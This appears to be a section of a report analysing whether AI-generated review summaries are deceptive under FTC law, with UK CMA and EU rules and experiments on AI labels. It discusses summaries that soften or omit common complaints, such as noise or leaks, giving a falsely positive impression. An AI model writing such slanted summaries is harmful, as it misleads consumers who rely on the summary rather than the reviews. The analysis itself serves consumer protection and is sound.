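### Do review summaries meet the test?

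Quan and Shen argue that TripAdvisor's summaries may meet all three conditions. They call the problem "soft deception" because the wording softens negative feedback, and they compare it to dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate users. They suggest that the FTC investigate summaries across platforms and apply its deception standard to how algorithms frame reviews.

The first condition depends on what a summary claims. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give the example of a camping goods shop that shows customers' ratings and reviews on its product pages. The shop thereby represents that the pages accurately reflect buyers' views, so withholding reviews with fewer than four stars would make the pages misleading. A summary headed "Customers say" makes much the same claim. The FTC's tolerance for opinions therefore gives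 a slanted summary little protection, because "guests loved the rooms" is a factual claim about what guests thought.

The Guides also tell advertisers not to organise or edit reviews in ways that "have the effect of distorting" what consumers think of their products. An accidental slant can have that effect just as a deliberate one can. However, the Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law rather than law themselves, and they don't mention AI summaries.

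Quan and Shen's evidence on this condition is incomplete because their scores measure how positive the language is, not what readers come to believe. When the meaning of a claim isn't obvious, the FTC may require evidence of how reasonable consumers understand it. Researchers could show people a hotel's summary, ask what share of guests they think complained about noise, and compare the answers with the reviews.

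The second condition is that people interpret the summary reasonably. A misunderstanding by a few people isn't enough, as in the FTC's example of someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a seller's claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Readers know that a summary leaves things out, but they can reasonably expect it to include a serious complaint that many customers made.

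On the third condition, Quan and Shen cite surveys in which up to 98% of consumers read reviews before buying and 58% of American adults said they refer to AI summaries when searching online. These figures show that reviews and search summaries are popular, but they don't show that a slanted review summary affects purchases. The San Diego experiment is better evidence, and its selection of summaries matters less here because a deception case would be about that kind of summary. The FTC may not need an experiment, because it presumes that information about a product's central characteristics is material, and often presumes the same of information about durability, performance and quality.

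A platform could reply that the reviews are still on the page. The FTC does consider whether consumers can find omitted information elsewhere, but it has also warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. In answers to questions from businesses, FTC staff similarly note that some shoppers see star ratings without looking at individual reviews. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw AI summaries of search results were less likely to click on the links below. The platform's reply is more convincing if the summary mentions the complaint and links to the reviews that describe it, as Wayfair's list of features did.

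The FTC judges the overall impression that a particular advertisement or page gives, so a small average slant would be a good defence of summaries in general but not of a misleading one. If a platform publishes a million summaries and 1% hide a serious fault, 10,000 pages are misleading, even if another 1% exaggerate a fault and bring the average slant to zero. The average also understates the slant for poorly rated hotels. A small average does affect the choice of remedy, since a rare error calls for correcting particular pages rather than banning summaries.

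The hardest objection to calling a slanted summary deceptive is that every summary has to leave something out. The FTC accepts that not all omissions are deceptive, even when consumers would benefit from the information. An omission is misleading if the missing information was needed to prevent a false impression. A summary of a kettle's reviews needn't mention that 2% of buyers disliked the colour. But if a third of buyers reported leaks, a summary that said "customers are happy with this kettle" and left out the leaks would give a false impression.

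The FTC's camping example offers platforms some support. The shop may reject all reviews that contain profanity, even if those reviews tend to be negative, as long as it treats positive ones the same way. A platform could argue that choosing the most common themes is an equally neutral rule, and that losing scattered complaints is a side effect. But a ban on swearing has a purpose unrelated to customers' opinions, whereas a summary exists to report them. Neutrality is therefore a weak excuse for a rule that regularly leaves out a third of those opinions.

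Quan and Shen have a plausible case that particular TripAdvisor summaries are deceptive, especially those that omit common complaints about poorly rated hotels. They have not shown that the summaries are deceptive as a group. To show that, someone would need to compare individual summaries with the complaints they left out and test what readers concluded.

### Rules and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

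The FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule, which took effect in October 2024, covers fake reviews, payment for positive or negative reviews, undisclosed reviews by insiders and the suppression of criticism. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations. A biased summary of genuine reviews doesn't fit easily into any of the rule's categories. FTC staff say the rule doesn't stop a shop from putting all its five-star reviews first, but that making negative reviews hard to find could still break the general law against deception. The same reasoning could apply to a summary that hides them.

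On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC issues warning letters for violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, the letters were the agency's first public step to enforce the rule. The FTC's (2025) template for the letters covers practices such as undisclosed insider testimonials and review websites that falsely appear independent.

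The closest American case involving AI concerned writing reviews rather than summarising them. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC accused Rytr of offering a tool that invented details for customer reviews. The FTC settled the case in 2024 and later cancelled the settlement on its own initiative, which it very rarely does.

The United Kingdom has more specific rules. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans companies from publishing "consumer review information" in a misleading way, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it. According to the CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025), this information includes overall summaries. The practice is automatically unfair, so the CMA doesn't need to show that a misleading summary affected anyone's decision. The Advertising Standards Authority's guidance, *Fake consumer reviews*, adds that giving positive reviews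 more prominence than negative ones can be misleading, and so can the reverse. A summary that exaggerates complaints could therefore break the rules too.

Under the CMA's guidance, a company that finds fake reviews must remove them and correct any AI-generated summary they have influenced. Zhai and Ching described such summaries on Amazon. Companies must also take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to prevent misleading summaries, and they remain responsible for information they publish even if someone else compiled it, according to the CMA's *Short guide for businesses* (2025). But none of the CMA's examples involves an AI summary that changes the tone of genuine reviews, so it is uncertain how strictly the regulator would treat one.

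In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists (CMA, *Fake and misleading reviews*). In the most relevant case, it is examining whether the food delivery company Just Eat's system inflated the star ratings of some restaurants and grocers (CMA, *Just Eat*, 2026). The CMA had made no finding when it opened the case. A star rating, like a summary, condenses many opinions, so a decision could indicate how the CMA would treat a slanted summary.

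*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had used its new powers to open 20 investigations by mid-October and had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April. After Meta launched a personal AI agent in the UK, the CMA (2026) reminded companies on 24 November that ordinary consumer law applies to AI products.

The newest relevant provision in the European Union is Article 50 of the AI Act, which Choi and colleagues describe as requiring companies to mark AI-generated content from August 2026. It is separate from the EU's general law on misleading commercial practices. A summary can be correctly marked as AI-generated and still misrepresent the reviews.

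### Why an AI label may not correct the slant

Choi and colleagues included such labels in their car-selling experiment, which had about 22,000 users in each group. They recorded purchases and how often users who looked at a car asked for an appointment with a dealer.

| Summary | Appointments, no label | Appointments, AI label | Buyers, no label | Buyers, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | 2.51% | 2.97% | 70 | 38 |
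| Strengths only | 2.70% | 2.47% | 85 | 87 |

The AI label increased appointments but cut the number of buyers by nearly half when the summary was balanced. The label made no real difference to the number of buyers when the summary left out a car's weaknesses.

A labelling rule could therefore give platforms an incentive to leave out the weaknesses. Holtz cautioned that the result comes from a couple of the experiment's groups and may not hold generally. It is a reason to test labelling rules before adopting them, but it doesn't prove that they fail.

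Choi and colleagues conclude that labelling can backfire, but they judge it mainly by sales. The weaknesses in their example of a balanced summary are that the car is expensive to buy and maintain and hard to park in a city. Someone who decides against a $62,000 car for those reasons may have avoided a mistake. But the label reduced purchases most for cars with high ratings and many reviews, so it may also have put some people off cars they would have liked. The researchers did not measure buyers' satisfaction, so the experiment can't show which effect was larger.

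A more basic problem is that the label doesn't show readers whether a summary is too positive, too negative or accurate, so they can't correct for any slant. If they trust all labelled summaries less, they will discount the accurate ones as well. Or they may not discount labelled summaries at all, as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found for other kinds of text.

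In the Princeton experiment, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book even with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, compared with 61.2% without them. That difference could be due to chance, but the warning and labels could also have reduced the share by as much as 12 percentage points.

Disclaimers have had similar problems in ordinary advertising. When the FTC tested advertisements with impressive testimonials, adding "Results not typical" did not adequately correct the impression that most customers would do as well. The FTC recommends giving the typical result instead, such as "the average homeowner saves $35 per month". A hotel summary could likewise include a sentence like "31 of the last 107 guests complained about noise". Unlike an AI label, this would show travellers how common the problem is. But it could also sway their opinions. Wang and colleagues cite a study of social media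 discussions in which showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers more likely to side with the majority.
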